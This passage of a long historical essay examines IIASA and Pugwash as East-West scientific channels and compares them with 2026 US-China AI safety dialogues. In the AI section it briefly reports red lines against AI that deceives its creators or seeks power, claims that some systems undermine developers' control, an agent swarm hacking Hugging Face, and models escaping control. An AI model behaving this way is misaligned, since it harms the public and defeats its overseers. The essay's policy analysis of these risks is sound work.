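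Førsund (1999), in *Modelling Transboundary Air Pollution*, called RAINS the best example so far of an environmental economics model that countries had used to design policy. IIASA's *The RAINS Model* describes it as the first computer model to be at the centre of negotiations on a major environmental agreement. It also asserts that the later Gothenburg Protocol of 1999, which set limits on sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, ammonia and volatile organic compounds, could not have been negotiated without something like RAINS. This second claim is hard to test, but it is at least plausible for a treaty covering four pollutants and dozens of countries. *RAINS model uncertainty and optimisation*, from INERIS, a French institute for industrial and environmental risks, acknowledges the model's political importance but finds several drawbacks, and says its ceilings meet the targets at the lowest cost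 "theoretically".

By 1994 the Warsaw Pact and the Soviet Union had dissolved, so the Oslo negotiations did not test whether hostile blocs would accept such a model's results. But IIASA had built RAINS in the 1980s for a convention to which both blocs belonged, and several features probably made it acceptable to both. The transfer coefficients came from a monitoring programme that the UN Economic Commission for Europe set up in 1977, with modelling centres in Oslo and Moscow. Governments supplied much of the data on their own emissions and ecosystems. Officials could run RAINS on a personal computer and compare its results with those from other groups' models. Negotiators chose the targets themselves, so a government could object to a target without disputing the science.

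IIASA's neutrality also helped, but probably less than the way governments used the results. A government facing an expensive cut had a strong reason to look for mistakes in the numbers behind it. No reader of the energy study had as direct an interest in checking it.

### Energy in a Finite World

Wolf Häfele's energy programme ran from 1973 to the early 1980s. More than 140 scientists from 20 countries put at least 225 person-years of work into it. Their final report, *Energy in a Finite World* (1981), included an 850-page technical volume. The report divided the world into seven regions and set out two scenarios for 1980 to 2030, called High and Low after their rates of economic growth.

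Häfele's team described a loop of three computer models. MEDEE-2 estimated how much energy each region would need from assumptions about population, economic growth and ways of life. MESSAGE, a linear programme, found the cheapest way to supply that energy. IMPACT calculated the capital, land, materials and labour this would require. The analysts were supposed to use IMPACT's results to correct their original assumptions about growth, then repeat the loop until everything was consistent.

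In both scenarios nuclear power supplied about 23 per cent of the world's energy in 2030. Much of that nuclear power came from fast breeder reactors, which produce more nuclear fuel than they consume. Häfele presented several such conclusions as "robust" in scientific journals and many lectures to policymakers.

Bill Keepin, a young analyst, came to IIASA in 1981 to work on the models and ended up investigating them. In *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios* (Keepin, 1983), he tried to reproduce the results with a pocket calculator. For oil in the region that included Western Europe and Japan, he took the cheapest category, assumed producers extracted it at the maximum rate the modellers had allowed, and moved to the next category when that ran out. He then added the maximum permitted imports. His curve matched the published scenario almost exactly. The same method worked for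 coal and gas, and for electricity it matched the High scenario until about 2010.

Keepin concluded that the modellers had largely fixed the results when they chose the constraints. A linear programme finds the cheapest solution that satisfies its constraints, so if they leave almost no choice, they effectively determine the solution. RAINS used the same mathematics, but countries could meet its targets with many different combinations of cuts, and the computer could search these for the cheapest.

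Where MESSAGE's limits left more than one option, tiny differences in cost could decide the result. In the model, electricity cost $136 per kilowatt-year from an ordinary reactor and $143 from a breeder. When cheap uranium ran out, the ordinary reactor's cost rose to $146. The breeder was then $3, or about 2 per cent, cheaper, and the model added breeders as fast as its limits allowed. The date of the switch depended on a guess about how much of the uranium was cheap. In the Low scenario for Latin America, the modellers had put 1.6 per cent of the region's uranium in the cheap category. Keepin calculated that if the share were 8.7 per cent, the region would build no breeders before 2030.

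He also found that the loop had never been closed. According to the technical volume, the link from IMPACT back to the growth assumptions existed only "in theory". The final report did not mention a 1975 IIASA study of an early version of MESSAGE, which found that a technology's share of the energy supply could vary from nothing to over 70 per cent as the assumed costs changed.

Keepin was careful to limit his criticism. He took no position on nuclear power, praised the programme's data and personal contacts, and pointed out that many of its scientists had nothing to do with the scenarios and that some strongly disagreed with them.

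### The defence

IIASA's modellers first responded that everyone in the field already knew this. Brian Wynne, a British sociologist of science, checked their answer against the programme's publications. In *Models, Muddles and Megapolicies* (Wynne, 1983), he found that the publications presented the models as an important source of the conclusions, and that Keepin's findings had surprised outside experts. Wynne thought any such study needs judgement, but he objected that the modellers had made theirs look like calculation.

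Häfele and his colleague Hans-Holger Rogner replied in *A Critical Appraisal of the Energy Scenarios?* (1984) that Keepin had misunderstood what the models were for. They said they had used the models to keep a mass of numbers consistent, not to forecast. They argued that the limits Keepin called arbitrary came from years of earlier work on resources, mines, ports and the speed at which industries can grow, and that the answer looked obvious once others had done that work: "There is nothing easier than a solved problem." They regarded the small range of feasible futures as a finding, because it showed how limited the world's options were.

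Häfele and Rogner also found a mistake in Keepin's work. He had claimed that in North America a 16 per cent rise in nuclear costs, together with a 7 per cent higher limit on coal mining, would eliminate nuclear power by 2030. But the 7 per cent was the increase in the total over fifty years, and his annual limit was almost 40 per cent higher by 2030. When Häfele and Rogner ran the model with the higher nuclear costs and a 7 per cent increase in the annual limit, nuclear power survived.

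Their own figures still support much of Keepin's case. In the original Low scenario, North American reactors produced an average of 491 gigawatts in 2030. In the new run they produced 160, and the breeders' output fell from 301 gigawatts to 37. A result that changes this much when one uncertain cost rises by 16 per cent is not robust. The defence that the models were used only to check consistency may well be true, but consistent numbers can still be wrong, so the policy conclusions then rest on the judgement of the people who chose the inputs.

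Keepin and Wynne took the dispute to a wider audience in the journal *Policy Sciences*, with *A technical appraisal of the IIASA energy scenarios* (Keepin, 1984) and *The institutional context of science, models, and policy* (Wynne, 1984). The dispute did lasting damage to the study's reputation. Schrattenholzer, who had himself documented MESSAGE for IIASA, still began *The IIASA scenarios of 1981 compared with the IEW results of 1992* (1992) by acknowledging the criticism. More recently, *Unpacking the modeling process for energy policy making* used the study to illustrate how models can close off alternatives by making some options look too certain.

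### Whether political balance helps to catch errors

Häfele's team argued that their study could not be one-sided because it involved so many nationalities and disciplines. But scientists from twenty countries can share the same assumptions about large power stations and central planning, or can leave the scenarios to a few colleagues.

Balance may even have made the problem worse. Häfele and Rogner explained that IIASA, as a meeting place for East and West, tried to stick to facts and avoid the perceptions of any one society. This was a sensible way to keep the peace. But choosing a figure for the cost of a breeder reactor in 2020 required judgement, and a team that had promised to deal only in facts would be tempted to present its judgements as data.

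Wynne put more weight on the lack of a community of specialists who could check one another's work. In an established science, specialists know one another's methods and can informally restrain exaggerated claims, but systems analysis covered so many subjects that it had no such community. The same weakness existed outside IIASA. In 1977 a review team found that the US government's main energy model was so poorly documented that outsiders could hardly tell whether officials had built it properly.

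IIASA deserves credit for letting Keepin work from the computer printouts and detailed documentation of the models, which an earlier critic had lacked, and for publishing his paper, Wynne's and the rebuttal in the same series. The disclaimer on its publications allowed it to do so without taking sides. But Keepin's paper appeared two years after the book, when Häfele had already presented its conclusions around the world. A balanced institute seems no better than any other at finding its own mistakes before publication, but it can tolerate someone who finds them later. The experience with RAINS suggests that the best protection against such mistakes is to give the work to people who will lose money if it is wrong.

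### Effects on people and on policy

Some of IIASA's best work came from unplanned meetings. James Vaupel, an American demographer, and Anatoli Yashin, a Russian mathematician, had come to the institute to work on different projects when they met in 1981. McDonald counts at least thirteen papers they wrote together there, and they kept collaborating long after they left.

Researchers at IIASA studied populations whose members differ in ways that statistics do not show. Suppose half of a group has a 2 per cent chance of dying each year and the other half has a 10 per cent chance. The group's death rate starts at 6 per cent. After ten years it has fallen to about 4.4 per cent because more of the higher-risk people have died, although nobody has become healthier. A demographer who sees only the average might conclude that the risk of death falls with age. Studying this problem took someone who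 knew the data and someone who knew the mathematics, and IIASA had brought them to the same place, although the problem itself had no connection with the Cold War.

Soviet scholars could also say things at Laxenburg that were difficult to say at home. At an IIASA conference in 1983, according to McDonald, they began publicly discussing the ideas of Nikolai Kondratiev, an economist whose theories Stalin had condemned in the 1930s. Rindzevičiūtė describes the institute as a rare zone of freedom where Soviet scientists could try out new ideas.

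Rindzevičiūtė also argues that this work changed how the Soviet Union was governed. Traditional Soviet planning assumed that the centre could set a target, issue orders and get the intended result. The models that Soviet scientists built with Western colleagues described economies and environments full of feedback and uncertainty, where an order might have effects that nobody wanted. Officials adopted these methods to plan better, but the methods also gave them reasons to doubt that they could control everything from Moscow. In her account, the techniques undermined the system they were supposed to strengthen, which is close to what some in Washington had hoped for in the 1960s.

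McDonald is more sceptical. He does not doubt that people on both sides came to understand each other better, although some Westerners who saw the Soviet system up close decided it was even worse than they had thought. But he finds little evidence that this understanding systematically influenced policy in any member country.

The two historians can both be right, because McDonald asks whether people influenced decisions after they went home, while Rindzevičiūtė looks for a slower change in what officials thought governing involved. Her thesis is harder to test because Soviet scientists also learned about systems analysis from books and their own institutes, and shortages and slow growth gave officials plenty of other reasons to lose faith in central planning. She makes a good case that IIASA contributed to the change, but the size of its contribution is much harder to determine.

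IIASA itself makes broader claims. It says that a 1980s study of water pollution is still the basis of water policy in Japan, the United States and the former Soviet Union, and that bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) have imitated the institute's approach. The first claim attributes a lot to a single study. The IPCC's approach does resemble IIASA's, but other organisations had also brought together scientists from many countries.

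RAINS remains the best-documented case of IIASA's research affecting policy. The governments were already negotiating and needed to know what each proposal would cost, so its influence didn't depend on a scientist returning home and persuading a ministry.

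## How the two institutions survived political crises

While IIASA's researchers were building their acid rain model, the institute had no support from the White House. Ronald Reagan became president in January 1981 and replaced bridge-building with isolation and pressure. By the end of 1982 the American government had stopped funding IIASA, and the Soviet government had come close to leaving it.

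### Spies and defectors

Officials on both sides had always worried about spying, and Eastern governments also feared that their scientists would not come home. This fear made recruitment difficult in countries such as Czechoslovakia. According to McDonald, several Eastern researchers asked Howard Raiffa about defecting. He discouraged them, because even a few defections would probably have ended the institute.

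IIASA had two main defences against intelligence agencies. Because the director chose the staff, a government found it harder to place an agent there than at other international organisations in Vienna. Nobody did confidential research, so an agent would have found no secrets to steal. Raiffa went further by keeping no confidential files and never locking his office.

These defences limited what a spy could learn at Laxenburg, but they didn't keep spies out. Over the years, staff suspected several colleagues from both East and West of spying. American officials were dismayed that Raiffa tolerated the suspects instead of confronting them. McDonald thinks the suspected Easterners were mostly there to watch their own countrymen. If so, Raiffa was probably right to tolerate them, since Moscow might not have let its scientists go unwatched.

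IIASA's open files did not help it answer an accusation about something outside the institute. In 1981 the British weekly *Now!* alleged in its final issue that Arkady Belozerov, the Soviet official in charge of IIASA's external relations, was involved in spying on oil exploration in the North Sea. Belozerov denied it, but after talking to IIASA's director, Roger Levien, he resigned immediately on the grounds that the allegation alone could damage the institute. He then returned to the Soviet Union.

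### The American withdrawal

The Reagan administration's first budget proposal halved the funds of the National Science Foundation's international division, which then chose to drop IIASA. The division said that other programmes mattered more, the Soviets did not reciprocate, and the research was poor. Philip Handler of the National Academy of Sciences protested, as did several Western European governments and several hundred American scientists. Congress restored the money for 1982, but the administration cut it again for 1983, this time also citing national security.

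Congress again rejected the first three reasons. On security it deferred to the president, although a House committee said it was "not clear that all the evidence has been fully evaluated". Frank Press, Handler's successor, told the White House in March 1982 that the Academy had reviewed the classified documents and still believed it should stay. Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, replied that the government was withdrawing its support completely. He cited "Soviet abuse of the Institute" and said continuing would be particularly inappropriate while the United States was protesting against martial law in Poland.

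The security charge is still in dispute. Some people familiar with the matter say the classified record clearly shows Soviet misuse and justified the withdrawal, while others call it an embarrassment to American intelligence. McDonald does not take a side. The Academy's position counts somewhat against the charge, though the Academy was defending a project it had helped create. The administration had also tried to cut the funding a year before it mentioned security, so spying was probably not the original reason, though the charge could still be true.

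### How the members kept it going

The government could stop its funding, but the Academy held the membership. After Keyworth's letter, the Academy gave notice that it would leave at the end of 1982. By then a group of IIASA's American supporters, chaired by Charles Maechling, the lawyer from Handler's negotiating team, was already looking for a replacement. Both the Academy and the administration promised not to obstruct the group. Raiffa approached the leaders of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a separate body in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which agreed to take over the membership. The two academies and IIASA's Council passed parallel resolutions, and the American Academy became the member on 1 January 1983.

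The American Academy had to find private money, and in 1983 it raised $1.15 million, 57 per cent of the dues it owed. IIASA could survive the shortfall because it had many members to share the dues, 17 in 1982. As a rough calculation, if the 15 smaller members each paid a sixth of what a superpower paid, the United States owed about 22 per cent of all dues, and the shortfall cost the institute about a tenth of its income from members. The same shortfall would have cost an institute with only two equal members more than a fifth.

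Britain left altogether when the Royal Society withdrew in 1982, citing the American decision and a "lack of intellectual merit" in the research plan. The Society later took back that criticism but never rejoined. Another British body, the Fellowship of Engineering, was willing to take its place but could not raise the money. French support also declined, and in 1993 the Council ended France's membership.

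In Moscow, officials asked why they should pay when the American government did not. Dzhermen Gvishiani had lost his most powerful protector when his father-in-law, Alexei Kosygin, died in 1980, and in 1982 the leadership decided to withdraw. Gvishiani brought together party secretaries to lobby his new superior, Guri Marchuk. Marchuk hesitated, then persuaded Yuri Andropov, the longtime KGB chief who was about to become the country's leader, and the Soviet Union stayed. It kept paying dues at the 1982 rate despite annual increases, and by 1986 it was paying about four-fifths of what it formally owed.

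The American government came back slowly. In 1984 Secretary of State George Shultz agreed to consider individual projects, each subject to a security review. The American Academy applied for $500,000 for six projects in October 1985, and the National Security Council rejected the application 17 months later. Later applications did better but still took 14 or 15 months. By 1987 the Americans were paying about half their dues, and most Eastern European members had cut their payments in convertible currency to match. Other members envied the Americans for paying less and choosing their favourite projects. The Council finally revised the official scale of dues to fit what members were paying.

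In 1989 the American Academy warned that it would leave IIASA unless the government restored full support by the end of the year. As late as August the State Department replied that its policy had not changed. But opposition within the government had already weakened. Early that year an official noted that the Defense Department no longer sent dozens of people to argue against IIASA whenever it was on a meeting's agenda. The fall of communist governments across Eastern Europe that autumn also helped, as did criticism of President George H. W. Bush over his administration's refusal to set targets for greenhouse gas emissions at a conference in the Netherlands. The administration had argued that too little was known about the costs, so it needed somewhere to study them, and IIASA already existed. In late November an interagency meeting concluded that security was no longer a reason to stay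 out. By May 1990 the government had agreed to support the research programme, although it still refused to call the money dues.

IIASA had also rearranged its computer connections and let two security experts from AT&T Bell Laboratories inspect them. McDonald could not determine which of these steps reassured the US government.

After the Cold War ended, the Council discussed whether to declare success and close the institute. The members decided to keep it open and focus on global environmental and economic change.

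### Pugwash in 1968 and 1982

Soviet-led troops invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968. Pugwash held its annual conference in Nice the next month and met in the Soviet Union, at Sochi, in 1969. In August 1982 it met in Warsaw, while Poland was under martial law. Keyworth had given martial law there as a reason for leaving IIASA five months earlier.

The American government could not have made a similar gesture by leaving Pugwash, because it had never joined. Pugwash had no government dues to lose and no shared building or staff that a dispute could paralyse. Scientists could decide for themselves whether to attend, if their governments let them travel. If a conference had been cancelled, they would have lost a week of discussion, far less than the years of joint work that would have ended if the institute at Laxenburg had collapsed.

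But because governments had little invested in Pugwash, they also lost little by staying away, as China's did for about 25 years. IIASA's members had put money, people and unfinished research into the institute, so when a government wanted to leave, scientists and officials at home had a reason to object. In 1982 such people kept both superpowers in the institute.

### Form and luck

IIASA's nongovernmental form allowed a private academy to keep the American place while the government was hostile. Because the institute had many members, the loss of income was manageable. The same legal form was not enough in Britain, where a successor was willing to take over the membership but had nobody to pay for it. McDonald considers the large American foundations critical, and no other member country had managed anything similar.

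The Soviet Union's decision to stay in IIASA depended on Gvishiani's connections and on two men changing their minds, so the institute's form can't explain it. Many of the people who rescued IIASA had also set it up. Raiffa found the new academy, Maechling led the planning group, and Shultz addressed his 1984 letter to McGeorge Bundy. Only ten years had passed since the signing, so they still knew whom to call. In a similar crisis twenty years later, most of them would have been retired or dead.

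McDonald suggests it was also lucky that the Cold War had two dominant powers, since relations between two may have been more stable than relations among many. By the late 1990s he thought IIASA had to satisfy more diverse interests than it had during the Cold War.

### IIASA after the invasion of Ukraine

Russian, American and Chinese bodies all still belong to IIASA. IIASA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 19 member organisations at the end of 2025, including the Russian Academy of Sciences, the National Natural Science Foundation of China and the US National Academy of Sciences, which had by then resumed the American membership. China joined in 2002, according to IIASA. Ukraine's academy of sciences and bodies from Iran and Israel are also members. Britain has rejoined, but France has not.

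Many Western institutions cut ties with Russian science after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. ALLEA, the federation of European academies, suspended the Russian and Belarusian academies. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, suspended new collaborations and later withdrew its scientists from committees in both countries, the Associated Press reported.

IIASA kept the Russian academy as a member. Albert van Jaarsveld, then its director general, signed a letter in *Nature* that argued for ending any collaboration with military implications but continuing work on climate, food and health. IIASA reported at the time that the letter warned that once an institution loses its standing as a neutral broker, that standing "is gone forever". IIASA researchers have since studied the war's effects on Ukraine and still publish with Russian colleagues on subjects such as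 the greenhouse gases that Russian forests and wetlands absorb and release.

ALLEA is also nongovernmental, so legal form cannot explain why the two responded differently. As a federation of European academies, ALLEA can suspend a member and continue its work. IIASA exists to connect rivals, so expelling one would have undermined its main claim to be useful. Its research subjects also made the decision easier, because few people in Vienna or Washington feel threatened by joint papers on topics such as peat fires.

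The old suspicions also returned in May 2025, when the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard* alleged that an IIASA researcher had links to a Russian foundation under EU sanctions. IIASA's *Official statement on recent media coverage in Der Standard* (2025) reported that he denied this and that an internal review had found no evidence for it. The statement became an annex to a reply in the Austrian parliament. As in 1981, the accusation concerned activities outside the institute, so IIASA could learn little about them from its own files.

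Financial problems may be a greater danger to IIASA than expulsions. It had 24 member countries at the end of 2020, according to its annual report for that year, and Brazil and Indonesia both left in 2024. Income from members fell by 22 per cent in 2025, from €11.4 million to €8.9 million, and employees made temporary individual contributions to cut costs. The institute ranks disruption from outside political and financial decisions as its biggest risk. It now gets about 71 per cent of its income from grants and contracts. Its funders include an office of the US Navy, even though it has a Russian member.

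China has promised to double its dues from 2026. This will help the budget, but the founders had the two superpowers pay equal dues so that they would have equal standing. The United States has provided a five-year grant that, according to an award notice reposted by FindGrants, covers American dues until July 2030, up to a total of $4.2 million.

The annual report says that the National Science Foundation will also replace the National Academy of Sciences as IIASA's American member, and IIASA's *United States of America* already lists the foundation as the member. The foundation is a government agency, and it dropped IIASA from its budget in 1981. The change may make payment more reliable while the government supports IIASA. But if a future administration wants to leave, IIASA's supporters will have to find an independent academy to take over the membership, because none will already hold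 it. Withdrawal is a real risk, since President Trump ordered the United States out of dozens of international bodies in January 2026, several of them concerned with research, according to Science Business' *US withdraws from multiple global research and technology organisations* (2026).

The rival powers still share a Council at IIASA, but few of its employees come from those countries. In 2025 about 4 per cent of employees were American, 4 per cent Chinese and 3 per cent Russian, while Austrians and Germans together made up 35 per cent, according to IIASA (2026).

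### Pugwash now

Pugwash still works mainly on nuclear weapons, and increasingly on how AI might affect them. Pugwash's *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025) describes an assembly of Nobel laureates and nuclear experts that it helped to host in Chicago in July 2025. After off-the-record discussions, the participants signed a declaration asking nuclear-armed states to keep meaningful human control over their weapons, allow more time for decisions and require at least two people to take part in any decision to use them.

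A year later Pugwash helped organise a second assembly at Castel Gandolfo, the papal estate near Rome. Participants included people from the AI industry as well as laureates, nuclear specialists and religious leaders. They discussed AI in nuclear command systems, autonomous weapons and the danger of a conflict escalating at "machine speed", according to Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War*. The assembly ended with the Rome Declaration, which sets out six principles on AI, nuclear weapons and military competition.

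These assemblies resemble the large meetings that Bertrand Russell argued for in 1957 as a way to address the world. Pugwash still holds smaller private meetings too, but the black boxes of 1962 came from six scientists, some of whom could get their governments to listen, and a famous person's signature on a declaration does not provide that access. A *Nature* feature that Pugwash quoted in 2025 reported that informal talks of the kind American and Soviet scientists once held are now less common. In the same feature, Karen Hallberg, a physicist and Pugwash's secretary general, said she was most worried by the tendency towards competition instead of cooperation, in science as well as in politics.

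## AI safety dialogues on the Pugwash pattern

Chinese and Western AI experts already meet in private, much as the Pugwash scientists did. The research group Concordia AI has counted twelve unofficial dialogues on AI safety, according to Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works in the field. The organisers invite people to attend in a personal capacity, keep the sessions closed and try to bring the same people back. It is harder to show that any government has acted on what the experts said.

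### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety resemble Pugwash most closely, because most of the participants are scientists. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first meeting in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Russell teaches at Berkeley, and Zhang, now at Tsinghua University in Beijing, used to be president of the internet company Baidu. The group met again in Beijing in March 2024, in Venice that September and in Shanghai in July 2025. At least eleven people, including a few organisers, signed all of the group's first three statements.

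The Safe AI Forum supports the meetings and takes no money from AI companies, which is probably wise given Pugwash's trouble with Cyrus Eaton. Fynn Heide, one of the Forum's founders, also helped to write a guide for organisers of such events. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) recommends several practices that Rotblat would have recognised. Nobody should reveal who said what, a deadlocked meeting should split into working groups, and participants should have time to get to know one another. In an approach closer to IIASA's than to Pugwash's, the guide also advises organisers to avoid dwelling on military uses of AI, because national security makes people think about winning.

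The participants' requests became more detailed over time. At Ditchley Park they mainly said that countries had to coordinate safety research and governance. In Beijing they listed "red lines" that would prohibit AI systems that can copy or improve themselves on their own, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. In Venice their requests concerned institutions and funding. In Shanghai they warned that some systems already showed a tendency to undermine their developers' control, and they asked for compulsory safety tests before release, monitoring afterwards, and red lines that outsiders could verify.

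Even the Shanghai requests are much vaguer than the black boxes of 1962. A diplomat who wanted to ban systems that "seek power" would first need a test for power-seeking and a score that counts as failing. The red line on cyberattacks has the same problem. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that in July a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. On a plain reading, developers had crossed the line, but nobody had agreed how to identify a violation or what should follow.

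The scientists have had good access to officials in China. After the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, they presented their conclusions to senior Chinese officials and company executives. In Venice, they presented them to policymakers and to Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. Their best-documented access to either superpower is in Beijing, much as Pugwash's was in Moscow. Guest and colleagues expected this because they thought Chinese participants would on average be closer to their government than American participants would be to theirs, citing the Soviet scientists at Pugwash as a precedent. They also warned that these connections might limit what the Chinese participants could say.

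The organisers keep the discussions private but publish a statement with the signatories' names. This is closer to what Bertrand Russell wanted in 1957 than to a Pugwash symposium. Guest and colleagues give a good reason for publishing something. If each country neglects safety because it assumes the other will too, it helps to know that experts in both are worried. The drawback is that participants have to agree on wording they can all defend at home, which will probably leave out half-formed technical ideas.

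### Brookings, Tsinghua and the nuclear statement

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Its participants discuss topics the guide advises organisers to avoid, including how AI could draw the United States and China into a conflict neither intended. In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), two of the American participants, former officials Ryan Hass and David Edelman, attribute the dialogue's survival to mutual interest rather than trust. Hass recalls meetings that seemed to achieve nothing, followed by sudden jumps in productivity.

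The dialogue has at least been more continuous than official contacts, which have often broken down. China suspended several military, law enforcement and climate dialogues in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two governments also held no formal talks on AI risks between May 2024 and the autumn of 2026.

The available evidence suggests that the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua was not the source of the 2024 statement in which Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement would be the dialogue's most obvious claim to influence, as the two institutions had by then been discussing AI and national security for about five years. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article on the 2026 talks, traces the statement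 to an official meeting in Geneva in May 2024. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), which Brookings itself published, argues that each government thought the restraint was a good idea for its own reasons, and that the two negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement. In the podcast, Hass asked Edelman how he would answer people who doubt that unofficial talks achieve anything. Edelman said that such talks let experts explore ideas that governments can disown, and that busy officials need the help. He did not mention the nuclear statement or any other idea that a government had adopted.

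The dialogue may still have contributed. Historians needed decades, and access to the Soviet archives, to trace Pugwash's part in the missile defence treaty, and they still disagree about it. But if both governments already favoured human control, as MacCarthy and Schonander believe, the experts had little persuading left to do.

A more recent parallel is just as hard to interpret. In May 2026 Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, who has spoken publicly for the Chinese side of the dialogue, suggested several narrow subjects for cooperation, including technical exchanges on safety testing and a way for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents. By November both were on the official agenda. However, such ideas were already in wide circulation. Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, proposed much the same in the same week, and it was the American government that put the incident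 system forward.

Unofficial experts can also misjudge what governments will accept. Kimmel asked seven former American officials who had taken part in talks with China, and six people involved in unofficial AI dialogues, to rate twelve possible topics for official talks. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive discussion: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. The unofficial participants were more optimistic about nearly every topic. Kimmel found most of these people through professional contacts, so the survey is weak evidence by itself. But the misunderstanding over nuclear inspections in 1962 arose partly from the same kind of misjudgment. Guest and colleagues sensibly recommend making sure that participants know the limits of one another's influence.

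### The official talks of 2026

The Geneva meeting of May 2024 went badly, although the nuclear statement followed it. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the Americans sent technical experts, the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Hass calls the meeting "shambolic". MacCarthy and Schonander say the Mythos announcement led the two governments to try again. When President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

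The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after four months. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that the first session took place in September, as part of the regular trade consultations. Trade consultations are an odd setting for AI safety. MacCarthy and Schonander had urged the governments to keep AI safety apart from disputes over chip exports and Chinese access to American models, and to send technical specialists along with senior officials.

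Xi then paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results. The seventh item establishes the AI dialogue, schedules its next session for November and provides for a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

Such a channel could be useful if, for example, an AI agent from one country malfunctioned and attacked a power company in the other. Officials would have to decide quickly whether it was an accident or a deliberate attack. Sun Chenghao, another Tsinghua researcher, told Lim and Kok that the system doesn't require the two sides to trust each other first, only to recognise that they are both vulnerable. He thinks it will need named contacts, emergency procedures and a way of classifying incidents.

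The record of earlier hotlines between the United States and China is not encouraging. In 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, the American defence secretary tried the two countries' crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

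The governments have published few details of the new channel. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. A Chinese negotiator told the commentary account 玉渊谭天, in *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in their November AI talks"), that time had been short in September and that the two sides would discuss specific questions in November. The account's suggested topics include what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, which incidents a government must report, how soon, and what happens if it doesn't. Unofficial experts could usefully work on these questions because the answers would be about as concrete as the black boxes.

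*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. If the Chinese government interprets this agreement as Bessent does, it extends the 2024 statement well beyond nuclear weapons. In the same week, the American government tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, and Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global regulation of AI.

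The November session may have been delayed. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the US and China discuss next on AI?") still described it as scheduled for that month. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Whether company staff attend

Companies hold much of the knowledge that these talks need, but only a few of their employees take part in the unofficial dialogues. The signatories in Beijing in 2024 included the chief executive of Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, and the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Zhipu's chief scientist and Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, signed the Venice statement. Bowman seems to be the only signatory employed by a leading American developer, though others may have attended without signing.

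The official talks have a bigger gap. Lim and Kok point out that the plans for the alert system do not involve the private sector, although a company would usually be the first to know that its model had escaped control. Edelman says in the podcast that when diplomats call a process intergovernmental, they generally mean that companies are not invited, even though companies developed most of this technology, with help from universities.

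Inviting more company researchers would not be enough, because they may not be free to say much. Researchers who attend in a personal capacity do not have to represent their employer, but they are still bound by any duty to keep its secrets. The scientists in 1962 could describe their seismic stations in a published statement. An Anthropic researcher who described Mythos in similar detail would be disclosing a product that the company has refused to show to a Chinese think tank. The law may also limit what researchers can share. In June 2026 the American government restricted foreign access to Mythos and to a more heavily safeguarded version, Claude Fable 5. It later lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limits the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users, according to MacCarthy and Schonander.

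### Leaks and political cover

Guest and colleagues worry that a participant might leak insights into how to build more powerful AI, which could speed up the race or help a reckless developer. Companies and universities that feared this might also refuse to let their people attend. In their guide, Guest and colleagues recommend forbidding technical specifics, choosing people who are likely to respect the rule, and concentrating on conceptual questions. This probably works, but it also helps explain why the dialogues have produced principles rather than designs.

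A few days of conversation among professors is a slow way to steal technology. In September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American models by collecting their output, a method called distillation. China calls the accusation groundless. If it is true, a rival can learn far more by using the products than by attending a dialogue. Dialogues would be riskier if companies sent engineers who knew about unreleased models.

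The other worry is that talks let a rival look responsible while it carries on as before. Kimmel describes American policymakers who think long negotiations suit China because they delay any change. Kimmel concedes that either government may want to talk and do nothing, and that China's record on earlier cyber and trade commitments gives some support to the critics, but thinks this is a reason to choose topics carefully, starting with dangers to both countries, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former officials add that talks would show Washington where China is advancing and where it is vulnerable. Beijing could learn the same about the United States, so this argument is unlikely to reassure anyone mainly worried about leaks.

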